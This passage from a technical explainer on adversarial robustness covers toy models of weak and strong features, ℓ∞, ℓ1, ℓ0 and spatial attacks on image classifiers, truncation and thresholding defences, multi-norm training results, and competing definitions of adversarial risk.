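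An ordinary classifier reads the extra number and is always right. An attacker with budget ε sets that number to zero and leaves z alone. If some fast classifier still did well, anyone could compute g quickly by putting a zero in front of z and running the classifier, which contradicts the choice of g. So every fast classifier drops to about chance. A slow one can round the attacked bits to recover z, compute g(z) directly and make no errors. Rounding works only if ε is below ½, because an attacker with a budget of ½ can move both 0 and 1 to ½. Nakkiran's informal version nevertheless allows any ε below 1.

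The formal version, for ε below 1/8, hides the fragile number better by spreading the label over many pairs of coordinates. Each coordinate on its own is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so none stands out. Only the gap between the two coordinates in a pair reveals the label. Because there are many pairs, random noise rarely destroys the signal in all of them.

This answers the complaint, but with a different mechanism, in which the fragile information is a perfect feature on a tiny scale and there is no vote. Nakkiran concedes that a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature, and offers a milder version in which g is hard only for neural networks of a certain size.

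### Learning which way each feature leans

Construction 1 assumes the classifier knows whether each feature tends to match the label y or its opposite, −y. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already studied a version where the classifier must learn this from examples. In their Bernoulli model, a hidden list θ holds one sign for each of d features. Feature x_i equals yθ_i with probability ½ + τ and −yθ_i otherwise. Construction 1 is the case where every θ_i is +1 and τ is 0.01.

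If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% standard error. The method is to take the example x, multiply it by its label and use the result as the weights. Each weight then matches the hidden sign with probability ½ + τ. On a new input, the weighted feature points toward the correct label if the old and new features are both typical or both atypical, which has probability

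(½ + τ)² + (½ − τ)² = ½ + 2τ².

The sum of d such terms has mean 4τ²d and standard deviation about √d, so the mean is about 4τ²√d times the standard deviation. With 10,000 features and τ = 0.08, this ratio is 2.56, and a classifier built from one example is right about 99.5% of the time. With τ = 0.01, the ratio is 0.04, and the same method would need about 34 million features to reach 99%.

A linear classifier learned this way is fragile. In the example with τ = 0.08, its mean margin is 256 and ‖w‖₁ is 10,000, so a budget of about 0.026 makes it a coin toss. A linear classifier that knew every hidden sign would have a mean margin of 1,600 and could withstand a budget several times larger. More examples close the gap, and Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound on how many a linear classifier needs. With τ proportional to d^(−1/4) and ε below 3τ, its expected robust error is at least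 ½ − γ unless the number of examples n exceeds a constant times

ε²γ²d / log(d/γ).

A rough calculation explains the form of this bound. After n examples, the learner's estimate of a hidden sign has a typical size of 2τ√n, where 1 means certainty. Each unit of weight therefore adds about 2τ × 2τ√n = 4τ²√n to the expected margin, while the attack subtracts ε. For the gain to match the loss, n must be about ε²/(16τ⁴), which is proportional to ε²d when τ is proportional to d^(−1/4). For budgets of the same order as τ, the learner needs roughly √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, compared with one example when there is no attacker. For budgets above 3τ, no linear classifier has a small robust error, however many examples it is trained on.

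Rounding, which Schmidt and colleagues call thresholding, removes the need for extra examples. It undoes any ℓ∞ attack with ε below 1, so the classifier learned from one example has at most 1% robust error as well. But in the Gaussian model from the same paper, every classifier needs the extra examples.

### Thresholding on real images

MNIST digits are nearly binary, since most pixels are almost fully black or white. Schmidt and colleagues therefore expected thresholding to help there. They replaced the first layer of a convolutional network, the standard type for images, with a fixed layer that computes two numbers from each pixel x:

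max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)).

Brightening a black pixel (brightness 0) by up to ε leaves both numbers at zero if ε is at most ½. This is milder than full rounding because darkening a white pixel still changes the output.

The networks with this layer needed far fewer training examples to reach a given robust accuracy. With ordinary training, without attacks, the layer gave close to the best robustness known at the time against attacks with a budget of 0.1. The original network could have learned these filters itself, and the fixed layer only reduces what the network can compute, so the improvement can't come from extra capacity. It fits the idea that the filters are hard to find from limited data.

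On CIFAR-10, the same change made no significant difference. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this to the photographs, whose pixels take many intermediate values. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) found a similar difference between the datasets for defences that round pixels to a few levels. The paper certifies that the defence resists any attack within the budget on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 even rounding schemes fitted to the data did badly against an attack designed to work around the rounding step.

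MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in many ways besides how binary their pixels are, so changing only the pixel values within one dataset is a cleaner test. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) did this for both datasets. After adversarial training on MNIST images converted to pure black and white, standard and robust accuracy were almost the same. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with pixel values pushed strongly toward the extremes were also quite robust, though such heavy saturation probably destroys some information in the photographs. These results are good evidence that the distribution of pixel values matters, and that success on MNIST is a poor guide to success on ordinary photographs.

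### When the attacker flips whole features

Rounding protects a vote only from an attacker who can't change a feature's sign. An ℓ0 attacker can replace a +1 with a −1, and because −1 is an ordinary feature value, rounding leaves it unchanged.

In Construction 1 with 10,000 features, the expected number of correct votes is 5,100, with a standard deviation of 50. Each flip turns a correct vote into a wrong one.

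| Features flipped | Expected correct votes | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,100 | 97.7% |
| 50 | 5,050 | 84% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 200 | 4,900 | 2.3% |

Changing 1% of the features is therefore enough to reduce the vote to chance accuracy. No other classifier can avoid this. The proof uses a coupling, which generates one input from each class together so that the two are as alike as possible.

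For each feature, we draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and use it for both inputs. In the input for y = +1, we set the feature to +1 if u is below 0.51 and to −1 otherwise. In the input for y = −1, the cut-off is 0.49. Each input on its own has exactly the distribution the model specifies for its label. The two inputs differ only where u lands between 0.49 and 0.51, which happens for about 200 of the 10,000 features, with a standard deviation of 14.

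The attacker can now make the two inputs identical by flipping half of the differing features when the label is +1 and the other half when the label is −1, about 100 in each case. The classifier then receives the same input for both labels, so its answer is wrong for one of them. With up to 120 flips, the attacker can do this for about 99.8% of pairs, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 50.1%.

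A better coupling lowers the number further. The count of +1s averages 5,100 in one class and 4,900 in the other, and its distribution has almost the same shape in both. If we pair inputs by rank, matching the highest count in one class with the highest in the other and so on down, the inputs in nearly every pair differ in 199 to 201 features. A budget of 101 flips per input is then enough to make the two inputs identical in nearly every pair.

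Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, proved that for attacks limited by an ordinary distance, the lowest possible robust error is exactly ½(1 − D), where D is the smallest share of pairs that any coupling leaves more than twice the attack budget apart. If the attacker can bring together every pair in some coupling, D is zero and the lowest possible robust error is one half.

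Accuracy and robustness do not conflict under this attacker. The majority vote is the most accurate classifier on unaltered data, and the number of flips that defeats it is enough, give or take one, to defeat any other classifier. The attacker's 100 flips equal √n only because n is 10,000. If the probability stays at 0.51, the attacker needs to flip about 1% of the features whatever the value of n. If the features instead get weaker as n grows, just fast enough to keep the vote's accuracy constant, the number of flips needed grows as √n, and the share of features that must be flipped shrinks toward zero.

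### Truncation and filtering for Gaussian features

Changing one sign-flip feature does limited damage because each feature counts for only one vote. Gaussian features have no such limit. If the classifier adds up their values, an attacker can decide the answer by changing one feature to minus a million. Any linear classifier that uses its input at all therefore has zero robust accuracy against an ℓ0 attacker with a budget of one feature.

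In *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) proposed a classifier called FilTrun, short for filtration and truncation. The truncation step multiplies each feature by its weight, discards the k largest and k smallest products, where k is the attacker's budget, and adds up the rest.

For example, let the products be 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to 1.3. An attacker changes the first to −1,000, which makes the sum −999.2. With k = 1, truncation discards −1,000 and 0.4, and the remaining three products add up to 0.4, which has the right sign again.

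Let M be the largest absolute value among the original products. Any value the attacker inserts beyond M is among the k most extreme on its side, so truncation discards it, and every surviving value lies within M of zero. Delgosha and colleagues used this to prove that the truncated sum after the attack differs from the ordinary sum before it by at most 8kM. For Gaussian features, M grows slowly, roughly as √(2 log d), so for large d a budget well below √d barely affects the result.

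The filtering step discards the strongest features before truncation because of how often an attacker must change a feature to erase it. To erase a feature, the attacker leaves its value alone if the sign is wrong for the label, and otherwise sometimes replaces it with a random number, with the probability chosen so that the final distribution is the same for both labels. For a weak feature, this requires a change only about 0.8ν_i of the time, where ν_i is the feature's mean divided by its standard deviation. In the basic model, with 10,000 features and ν_i = 0.03, the attacker can erase all the information in the input by changing about 240 features on average.

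Erasing a feature thus uses an amount of the attacker's budget proportional to ν_i, while the feature contributes ν_i² to the classifier's squared signal-to-noise ratio. A feature ten times as strong contributes a hundred times as much but takes only ten times as much of the budget to erase. An attacker with a limited budget therefore does the most damage by erasing the strongest features, so the classifier drops them in advance and relies on the rest.

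Delgosha and colleagues proved that FilTrun is asymptotically optimal if the features are independent given the label and their means and variances are known. As d grows, FilTrun's robust error approaches the lowest any classifier can achieve, ignoring logarithmic factors in the attacker's budget. They left open whether this holds for correlated features.

The attacker's power depends on how the signal is spread across the features. Delgosha and colleagues scale the features so that the best classifier is right 84.1% of the time without an attack. If all d features are equally strong, there is a sharp threshold near √d changed features. Well below it, FilTrun's accuracy approaches 84.1%, and well above it, every classifier is reduced to guessing.

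If the signal is instead split equally among groups of one strong feature, two weaker ones, four weaker still and so on, accuracy falls gradually. The best possible accuracy against about d^(1/4) changes is 76%. This figure comes from the paper's general theorem, because the formula printed for the example omits a square root. Reaching 76% requires the classifier to discard half of its squared signal, which also lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs, so there is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in this case.

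All of these guarantees apply in the limit of very large d. With 10,000 equally strong features, the published upper bound on FilTrun's error is above one half even when the attacker changes only one feature, so it guarantees nothing at that size.

*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) extended the threshold for equally strong features to many kinds of smooth noise. Its classifier converts each feature into a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the feature's value is under one label than the other, and then truncates the sum of these ratios. The theorem doesn't cover sign-flip features because their noise is not smooth, but the threshold in the flip-counting example is of the same order.

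### Truncation inside neural networks

*Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) showed that the separate filtering step is unnecessary for independent Gaussian features. Training that minimizes the truncated sum's robust error over the weights can set the weights of harmful features to zero, and the result is still asymptotically optimal. This is useful because filtering takes a lot of computation, as *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024) notes.

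The 2024 paper also dropped the assumption that the classifier knows the distribution. It proved that, for any distribution, adversarial training on enough examples brings a truncated linear classifier close to the best one of its kind. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to d times k, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that training always finds the worst attack, which is hard with an ℓ0 attacker because there are so many sets of features to try.

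Beliaev and colleagues then applied truncation to neural networks. They replaced each weighted sum in the first layer of a five-layer MNIST network with a truncated one, using k = 10. For CIFAR-10, they truncated the input to VGG-19, a convolutional network, a step they describe as heuristic. They trained the networks on attacks from sparse-rs, a program that searches at random for a few pixels to change. The table shows their results when the attacker could query the network 5,000 times per image.

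| Network, after adversarial training | Standard accuracy | 3 pixels changed | 8 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7% | 93.0% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 87.7% | 39.7% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10, truncated | 87.3% | 67.8% | 53.1% |

Truncation barely reduced standard accuracy and greatly improved accuracy under attack. But the accuracies under attack are upper limits, since a longer search might find more successful attacks. For the truncated MNIST network with eight changed pixels, accuracy fell from 85.9% after 300 queries to 73.2% after 1,000 and 58.8% after 5,000, with no sign of levelling off.

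These attacks could also give a pixel a value up to a hundred times beyond the normal range, and discarding extreme values helps most against such changes. Beliaev and colleagues measured the median number of pixels a second attack had to change to fool each network. On MNIST, with the hundredfold range, the median was 1 pixel for the ordinary network and 17 for the truncated one. With normal pixel values, the medians were 13 and 21. The truncated network's advantage with normal values was larger on CIFAR-10, where the medians were 3 pixels for the ordinary network and 17 for the truncated one.

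Later work has focused more on the attacks used in training. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) names sAT and sTRADES as the most effective defences against sparse attacks. Both are forms of adversarial training that use an attack called Sparse-PGD. Adversarial training did not help Beliaev and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network, but that may be partly because of the attack they trained on or the extreme pixel values they allowed.

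## How the type of attack decides which features are robust

In the distribution with one reliable feature, x_1 is robust and the weak features are fragile only because the attack is limited in ℓ∞ norm. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) showed that under an ℓ1 limit, the weak features are robust and x_1 is fragile, and that no classifier can resist both kinds of attack.

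### Opposite strengths

An ℓ1 attacker can divide the budget among the features in any way. A budget of 2 is enough to move x_1 from +1 to −1. Spending it on the weak features instead shifts their sum S by at most 2, which hardly matters when S has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can move x_1 by only 0.06, but can shift S by 600.

| Rule | No attack | ℓ∞ attack, 0.06 | ℓ1 attack, 2 | Average under the two attacks |
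|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read x_1 alone | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Average the weak features alone | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.86% | 50% |
| Bayes-optimal rule | 99.95% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 50% |
| Always answer +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For a linear classifier, the dual norms explain the reversal. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. An ℓ1 attack lowers it by ε times the largest absolute weight, because the attacker does best by putting the whole perturbation on that weight's feature. Spreading the weight over many features therefore protects against ℓ1 attacks and exposes the classifier to ℓ∞ attacks.

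Other norms fall in between. The ℓr norm is the r-th root of the sum of the r-th powers of the absolute changes. Moving x_1 from +1 to −1 has size 2 in every such norm, while shifting all d weak features by 2η has size 2η·d^(1/r).

| Norm | Cost of reversing x_1 | Cost of reversing the weak features |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | 600 |
| ℓ2 | 2 | 6 |
| ℓ4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 0.06 |

If η = 3/√d, the last column equals 6·d^(1/r − 1/2). As d grows, this value rises for r below 2, falls for r above 2 and stays at 6 for r = 2.

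### Why no classifier resists both

Tramèr and Boneh call two types of attack mutually exclusive perturbations if every classifier's error, averaged over the two, is at least as high as that of guessing, which is 50% for two classes. They proved that an ℓ∞ attack of size 2η and an ℓ1 attack of size 2 are mutually exclusive for this distribution.

The proof uses one fixed attack of each type. The ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature, which gives the weak features the distribution of the opposite class. The ℓ1 attacker replaces x_1 with −x_1, which gives x_1 the distribution of the opposite class.

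Suppose the label is +1 and the ℓ∞ attacker acts. The classifier then receives an x_1 typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. If the label is −1 and the ℓ1 attacker acts, the classifier receives exactly the same mixture. It must therefore answer +1 with the same probability, a, in both cases, and this answer is right in the first and wrong in the second. Let b be the probability of answering +1 when x_1 is typical of −1 and the weak features are typical of +1. Then

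accuracy after the ℓ∞ attack: ½a + ½(1−b)

accuracy after the ℓ1 attack: ½(1−a) + ½b.

These always add up to 100%, so they average 50%. The best attacks within each budget do at least as much harm as these two, which completes the proof. An attacker who can choose the more damaging type for each input does at least as much harm as the average of the two types, so no classifier can beat guessing against that attacker either.

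The argument holds for any p, even p = 1, where x_1 is a perfect feature, but it requires an ℓ1 budget of at least 2. With a budget of 1.9, the attacker can move x_1 from +1 only to −0.9, a value that neither unaltered inputs nor the ℓ∞ attack produces. A classifier can use the sign of x_1 when its absolute value is at least 0.94 and otherwise average the weak features. In the running example, this rule is right about 95% of the time under either attack. As with rounding, the protection comes from the gap between the values −1 and +1.

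### Rotations, translations and mixed attacks

Rotating or shifting a photograph slightly can also mislead a classifier. To model this, Tramèr and Boneh arranged the features on a two-dimensional grid and replaced the sign-flip feature with one that follows a bell curve centred on y. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them changes nothing, and the attacker can only move x_1 to one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

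The attacker can use this ability to imitate the ℓ1 attack. Weak features have a standard deviation of 1, so at least one of the 49 will usually have a value that looks like an x_1 from the opposite class. The attacker swaps that value with x_1. The original x_1 is then one slightly odd value among many noisy ones, and it becomes harder to spot as N grows.

The matching argument from the ℓ1 proof then gives an average error of at least ½ minus a term that shrinks as 1/√N. (The last line of the published proof has a minus sign where it needs a plus.) For N = 49, η = 2/√d and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has less than 10% error under the ℓ∞ attack and another has less than 10% under the spatial attack. By a numerical estimate, no single classifier has an average error below about 42.5% across the two attacks.

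An attacker might also combine two types of attack on the same input, for instance by using 60% of one budget and 40% of the other. If both attacks are limited by norms, this reduces a linear classifier's margin no more than the stronger attack would alone, because the combined change is a weighted average of the changes the two full attacks would cause.

Nonlinear classifiers can be more vulnerable to such mixtures. In one of Tramèr and Boneh's examples, the ℓ∞ budget is 1.5η and the ℓ1 budget is 3. A rule that combines the sign of x_1 with the weak features is right at least 65% of the time against either attack alone. An attacker who mixes the two can use two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to shift every weak feature by η, which erases the weak signal, and one third of the ℓ1 budget to set x_1 to zero. No classifier can then do better than chance. Combining ℓ∞ changes with rotations and translations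 can give a stronger attack even on linear classifiers.

### Joint robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh then looked for the same conflict in real images. They trained some networks against one type of attack and others against several. For the networks trained against several, they used either every attack on each image or only the most damaging one. They mainly measured union accuracy, the share of images that a network labels correctly under all the attacks.

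If there were no conflict, one network could match each specialist against that specialist's attack. Its union accuracy could then be as high as the lowest specialist score, which the second column gives.

| Data and attacks | Possible without a conflict | Best joint network | Same network, mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 71.8% | 52.4% | — |
| MNIST: ℓ∞ and rotation-translation | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
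| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ and rotation-translation | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |

Joint robustness usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error. As the theory suggests, mixing the two attacks helped the attacker much more when one of them was spatial.

The exception is MNIST with three norms, where the drop was about 19 points, partly because of gradient masking. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find a harmful change, and they fail if the loss is flat around an image, even when a misclassified image lies nearby.

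The MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks learned threshold filters much like the ones Schmidt and colleagues built in by hand. These filters don't respond to a black pixel until its brightness passes 0.3, which was exactly the ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 attacker can push some pixels past 0.3, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so it can't be used to choose which ones. The network was right 78.1% of the time against a gradient-following ℓ2 attack, but only 14.0% of the time against an attack that used only the network's answers.

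The jointly trained networks learned the same filters. The best of them kept 75.7% accuracy under the gradient-following ℓ2 attack but 59.7% under the gradient-free one. The attacks used in its training had therefore missed weaknesses, so the 52.4% can't be used to estimate how much the three norms conflict.

The conflict also appears on CIFAR-10, but it is much milder than in the toy model. If the attacks were mutually exclusive, average accuracy could not exceed guessing, which is 10% with ten classes. The best joint network averaged 64.1% under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Its union accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under both attacks, was only three percentage points lower. For most images, then, the network resisted both attacks or neither, whereas in the toy model resisting one attack tends to mean failing under the other.

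Some of the loss may also come from training rather than from the data. The joint CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy in training, so they failed only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh also note that rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. A program that checked for these pixels and passed each image to the appropriate specialist would average about 77% accuracy over the ℓ∞ and spatial attacks. The jointly trained networks averaged at most 73.0%, so they had not learned this simple rule.

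### Training against several norms in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods need less computation to train for joint robustness, but union accuracy is still low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines specialised subnetworks and chooses among them for each input. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its union accuracy under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks is 18.2%, compared with 15.9% for the better of two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, another set of photographs, its union accuracy is 39.7%, compared with 37.5%, and its standard accuracy is 73.6%.

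In the toy model, choosing among specialists would be useless. An input from one class after the ℓ∞ attack looks exactly like an input from the other class after the ℓ1 attack, so nothing in the input shows which specialist to trust.

*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing multi-norm method, and reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, also lose robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attacks come from three norms.

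Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, tested 21 attacks, including some not defined by a norm, such as artificial snow, fog and blur. They began with a CIFAR-10 network that already resisted ℓ∞ attacks, trained it briefly against one attack at a time and measured how its accuracy changed against the others. Training against ℓp attacks helped against most other kinds, but training against most other kinds reduced ℓp robustness. Added together, the changes amounted to a net loss of accuracy.

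Their own method trains on one attack at each step, chosen by how much recent training on each attack has helped or harmed robustness to the others. On CIFAR-10, it reached 85.3% standard accuracy and averaged 52.9% over the three norms. Several rival methods averaged slightly more, up to 54.0%, but those that computed every attack at every step took about 20 times as long.

These averages are not comparable with union accuracy, although *Generalist++* (2025) calls the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy "union". In the toy model, reading x_1 alone gives an average of 47.5% but a true union accuracy of zero.

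### How far the attack moves an input

One objection to the toy model is that its ℓ∞ attack changes each feature only slightly but is large in Euclidean length. Shifting each of the d weak features by 2η gives a length of 2η√d, which is 6 in the running example. The two class means lie at +η and −η in every weak coordinate, so the attack moves the mean of one class exactly onto the mean of the other in those coordinates.

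With η = 3/√d, this distance stays at 6 however many features there are, but the ℓ∞ budget needed to cover it shrinks as 1/√d. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any coordinate, and adding weak features spreads the same distance over more coordinates, so each one needs to change less.

A larger d, by contrast, does not help an ℓ2 attacker. The weak vote is right 97.7% of the time against a budget of 1, 84% against a budget of 2, and 50% against a budget of 3. A budget of 2 is enough to reverse x_1 completely, so under this norm the weak features together are more robust than the reliable one.

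The objection doesn't affect the theorems, because they state their budgets in the ℓ∞ norm, but it does make the toy attack a poorer model of an invisible change. Still, a length of 6 is short compared with the distance between two typical inputs from the same class, which the noise makes about 141. In real ℓ∞ attacks, small changes to many numbers also add up to a substantial Euclidean length. Wang, Wei and colleagues used budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget.

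### Whether the attack changes the correct label

An attack that moves an input to the centre of the other class may also change its correct label. For example, suppose an input has label +1 and x_1 = +1, and the attack changes S from 300 to −300. Among unaltered inputs with x_1 = +1 and S = −300, those labelled −1 outnumber those labelled +1 by about 3.5 million to one. The usual definition of robust accuracy still counts a prediction of −1 as an error.

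Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that this definition creates an illusory conflict between accuracy and robustness. They judge a classifier f against a reference classifier g, such as human vision. A change δ within the budget is adversarial only if

- f and g agree on the original input,
- g gives the same answer for x and x + δ, and
- f gives a different answer for x + δ.

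The adversarial risk of f is the share of inputs for which such a change exists.

If g is Bayes-optimal, the conflict disappears for any distribution. The rule f = g has the best possible standard accuracy, and its adversarial risk is zero because f's answer can't change unless g's does. In the toy model, the Bayes-optimal rule therefore counts as perfectly robust, although an attack with a budget of 0.06 changes nearly all its answers.

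Weak features can still make a classifier vulnerable under this definition if it uses them imperfectly. Suggala and colleagues proved this for a classifier that uses only half of a set of equally weak Gaussian features. In the basic model without x_1, averaging 5,000 of the 10,000 features gives the right answer 98.3% of the time. An attacker can lower those 5,000 features and raise the other 5,000 by 0.06 each. This leaves the sum of all 10,000 unchanged, and so the Bayes-optimal answer is unchanged, but the classifier that averages only the first 5,000 is now right just 1.7% of the time. Suggala and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is still necessary, because real training never finds the exact Bayes-optimal rule.

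They also showed that the usual definition produces no conflict between accuracy and robustness when some Bayes-optimal rule almost never changes its answer within the attack budget of an input. In their example, the inputs fill two squares separated by a gap of 2, and 30% of the labels are wrong at random. Up to an ℓ∞ budget of 1, which is half the gap, training under attack still gives the lowest possible standard error of 30%. With a larger budget, the error can rise because the attacker can move inputs from both squares to the same point. This threshold is the same however noisy the labels are.

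The toy model fails this condition for nearly every input at a budget of 0.06. For CIFAR-10, Suggala and colleagues cite a user study suggesting that the condition fails at a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual budget. They leave open whether it holds at the usual budget.

### A different radius for each input

Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, object to using one attack budget for the whole distribution. Their earlier paper, *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), gives an extreme case. Half the inputs are at one point with label 0 and half are at another with label 1, and the points are closer together than the attack budget. The accurate classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs but fails on all of them under attack. A classifier that gives both points the same label is right half the time with or without an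 attack, which makes it the robust optimum. The two optimal classifiers disagree on half of the inputs, so no learning method can converge to both.

Their alternative, the adaptive robust loss, adjusts the radius to the input. It uses the largest ball around each input within which a Bayes-optimal rule keeps the same answer. A classifier fails on that input if it gives the wrong label or changes its answer anywhere in the ball.

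Suppose an input in the toy model has label +1 and S = 300. If x_1 = +1, the Bayes-optimal rule changes its answer when S falls below −49. This takes a change of 349/10,000 in every weak feature, so the ball has an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.035. If x_1 = −1, the radius is 0.025. An attack of size 0.06 is outside both balls, so the definition doesn't require a classifier to resist it.

The next table compares the definitions. It assumes that the Bayes-optimal rule reads only the sign of x_1.

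| Rule | Standard error | Usual robust error, ε = 0.06 | Adversarial risk relative to the Bayes-optimal rule, ε = 0.06 | Adaptive robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read x_1 alone | 5% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Average the weak features alone | 0.13% | 99.87% | about 95% | about 95% |
| Bayes-optimal rule | 0.05% | 99.4% | 0% | 0.05% |

Under both alternatives, the Bayes-optimal rule passes and the weak average fails, although the two rules disagree on only about 0.13% of unaltered inputs. When x_1 is right, an attacker can move S from 300 to −20, which changes the weak average's answer but not the Bayes-optimal rule's. The adaptive loss is a very strict standard. The weak average is almost as good as the Bayes-optimal rule, but it fails because it withstands a change of 0.030 and the Bayes-optimal rule withstands 0.035.

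The adaptive loss also depends on the Bayes-optimal rule, which is unknown for real data. Chowdhury and Urner therefore propose an estimate from labelled examples. They measure the distance from each example to the nearest one with a different label, and use a radius of up to half that distance.

This estimate doesn't work on the toy data. In 10,000 noisy dimensions, the nearest example from the other class is roughly 140 away in Euclidean distance, so the radius would be about 70, but the class means are only 6 apart. At that radius, even the Bayes-optimal rule would fail on essentially every example. Chowdhury and Urner proved that training on random points from such balls preserves the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification in the long run, but only when the input fully determines the label. Their guarantee also requires a number of examples that grows faster than 3^d.

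### What a person would still see

The usual reply to the changed-label objection is that a person looking at an attacked photograph of a dog still sees a dog, so the correct label hasn't changed, regardless of the pixel statistics. Tsipras and colleagues found that the representations learned by robust models tend to align better with human perception, which offers some support for a link between human vision and robust features.

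Suggala and colleagues' definition can accommodate this reply, because g can be a person. If the person in the toy model reads only x_1, an attack of 0.06 never changes their answer. Using this person as the reference, with the same classifier and attack, raises the Bayes-optimal rule's adversarial risk from zero to about 94%.

Suggala and colleagues defend the Bayes-optimal reference because people often supply the labels, which would make human judgement Bayes-optimal by definition. But if people labelled the toy data by reading x_1, then x_1 would always equal y. A classifier that used only x_1 would be perfectly accurate and would resist every ℓ∞ attack with a budget below 1, so there would be no trade-off. The toy model's trade-off requires labels that reflect information people miss. It could arise with medical scans labelled by a later biopsy, because faint patterns in the scan might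 predict the result better than a radiologist can.

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that there is still no agreed definition of adversarial risk. For photographs, the choice of definition matters less if the classes are far enough apart. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, 2023) take human robustness in vision as a reason to doubt that general impossibility results apply to natural data. They show that whether a robust classifier exists depends on how concentrated the data are in small regions of the input space. In the toy models, the weak features have independent noise in every coordinate, which spreads each class widely and leaves no empty gap between the classes.

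## How many examples a robust vote needs

When the data has one reliable feature and many weak ones, extra examples can't make a classifier both highly accurate and robust. By contrast, the Gaussian model that Schmidt and colleagues studied allows a rule that is almost perfect with or without an attack, but learning that rule from examples is difficult.

### Two round clouds

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, each of the d features x_i is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean yθ_i and standard deviation σ, so the inputs form two round clouds centred at θ and −θ. The learner doesn't know the vector θ, which has length √d, so a typical θ_i is about 1 in size. The noise σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). With 100 million features, d^(1/4) is 100, so a feature with a mean of 1 might have a standard deviation of 50.

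If every θ_i is 1, dividing the features by σ gives the basic model with η = 1/σ. The features are still weak, but η shrinks only as d^(−1/4), more slowly than the 3/√d in the earlier examples, so the full vote is much stronger.

Someone who knew θ could use it as the weights. The margin would then have mean d and standard deviation σ√d, and an ℓ∞ attack would lower it by ε‖θ‖₁, which is at most εd. With d = 100 million, σ = 50 and ε = ¼, at least three quarters of the mean margin, or 150 standard deviations, would remain after the attack, so a robust rule exists.

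### One example is enough without an attacker

As in the sign-flip model, the learner can turn a single labelled example into the weights w = yx. Each weight is θ_i plus noise fifty times as large, so where θ_i is 1, the weight has the right sign only 50.8% of the time.

Even so, the vote is usually right on a new input. The margin has a mean of about d and a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂. Since the weights are mostly noise, ‖w‖₂ is about σ√d, so the mean is about √d/σ² standard deviations above zero. If σ is half of d^(1/4), this ratio is 4 whatever the number of features, and the classifier is right 99.997% of the time. An accuracy of 99% needs a ratio of 2.33, which allows σ up to about 0.66·d^(1/4). The model's noise grows as d^(1/4) because that is the most noise at which one example is still enough.

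### How the attacker exploits the noise

With n examples, the natural rule is to average the products yx and use the result as the weights. The noise in each weight then has standard deviation σ/√n.

This noise averages out of the mean margin, which stays near d, but it increases ‖w‖₁ and so strengthens the attack. While noise dominates the weights, their average size is about 0.8σ/√n, so the attack lowers the margin by about 0.8εdσ/√n. This reduction is smaller than the mean margin d once n exceeds roughly 0.64ε²σ². With σ proportional to d^(1/4), the number of examples needed is proportional to ε²√d.

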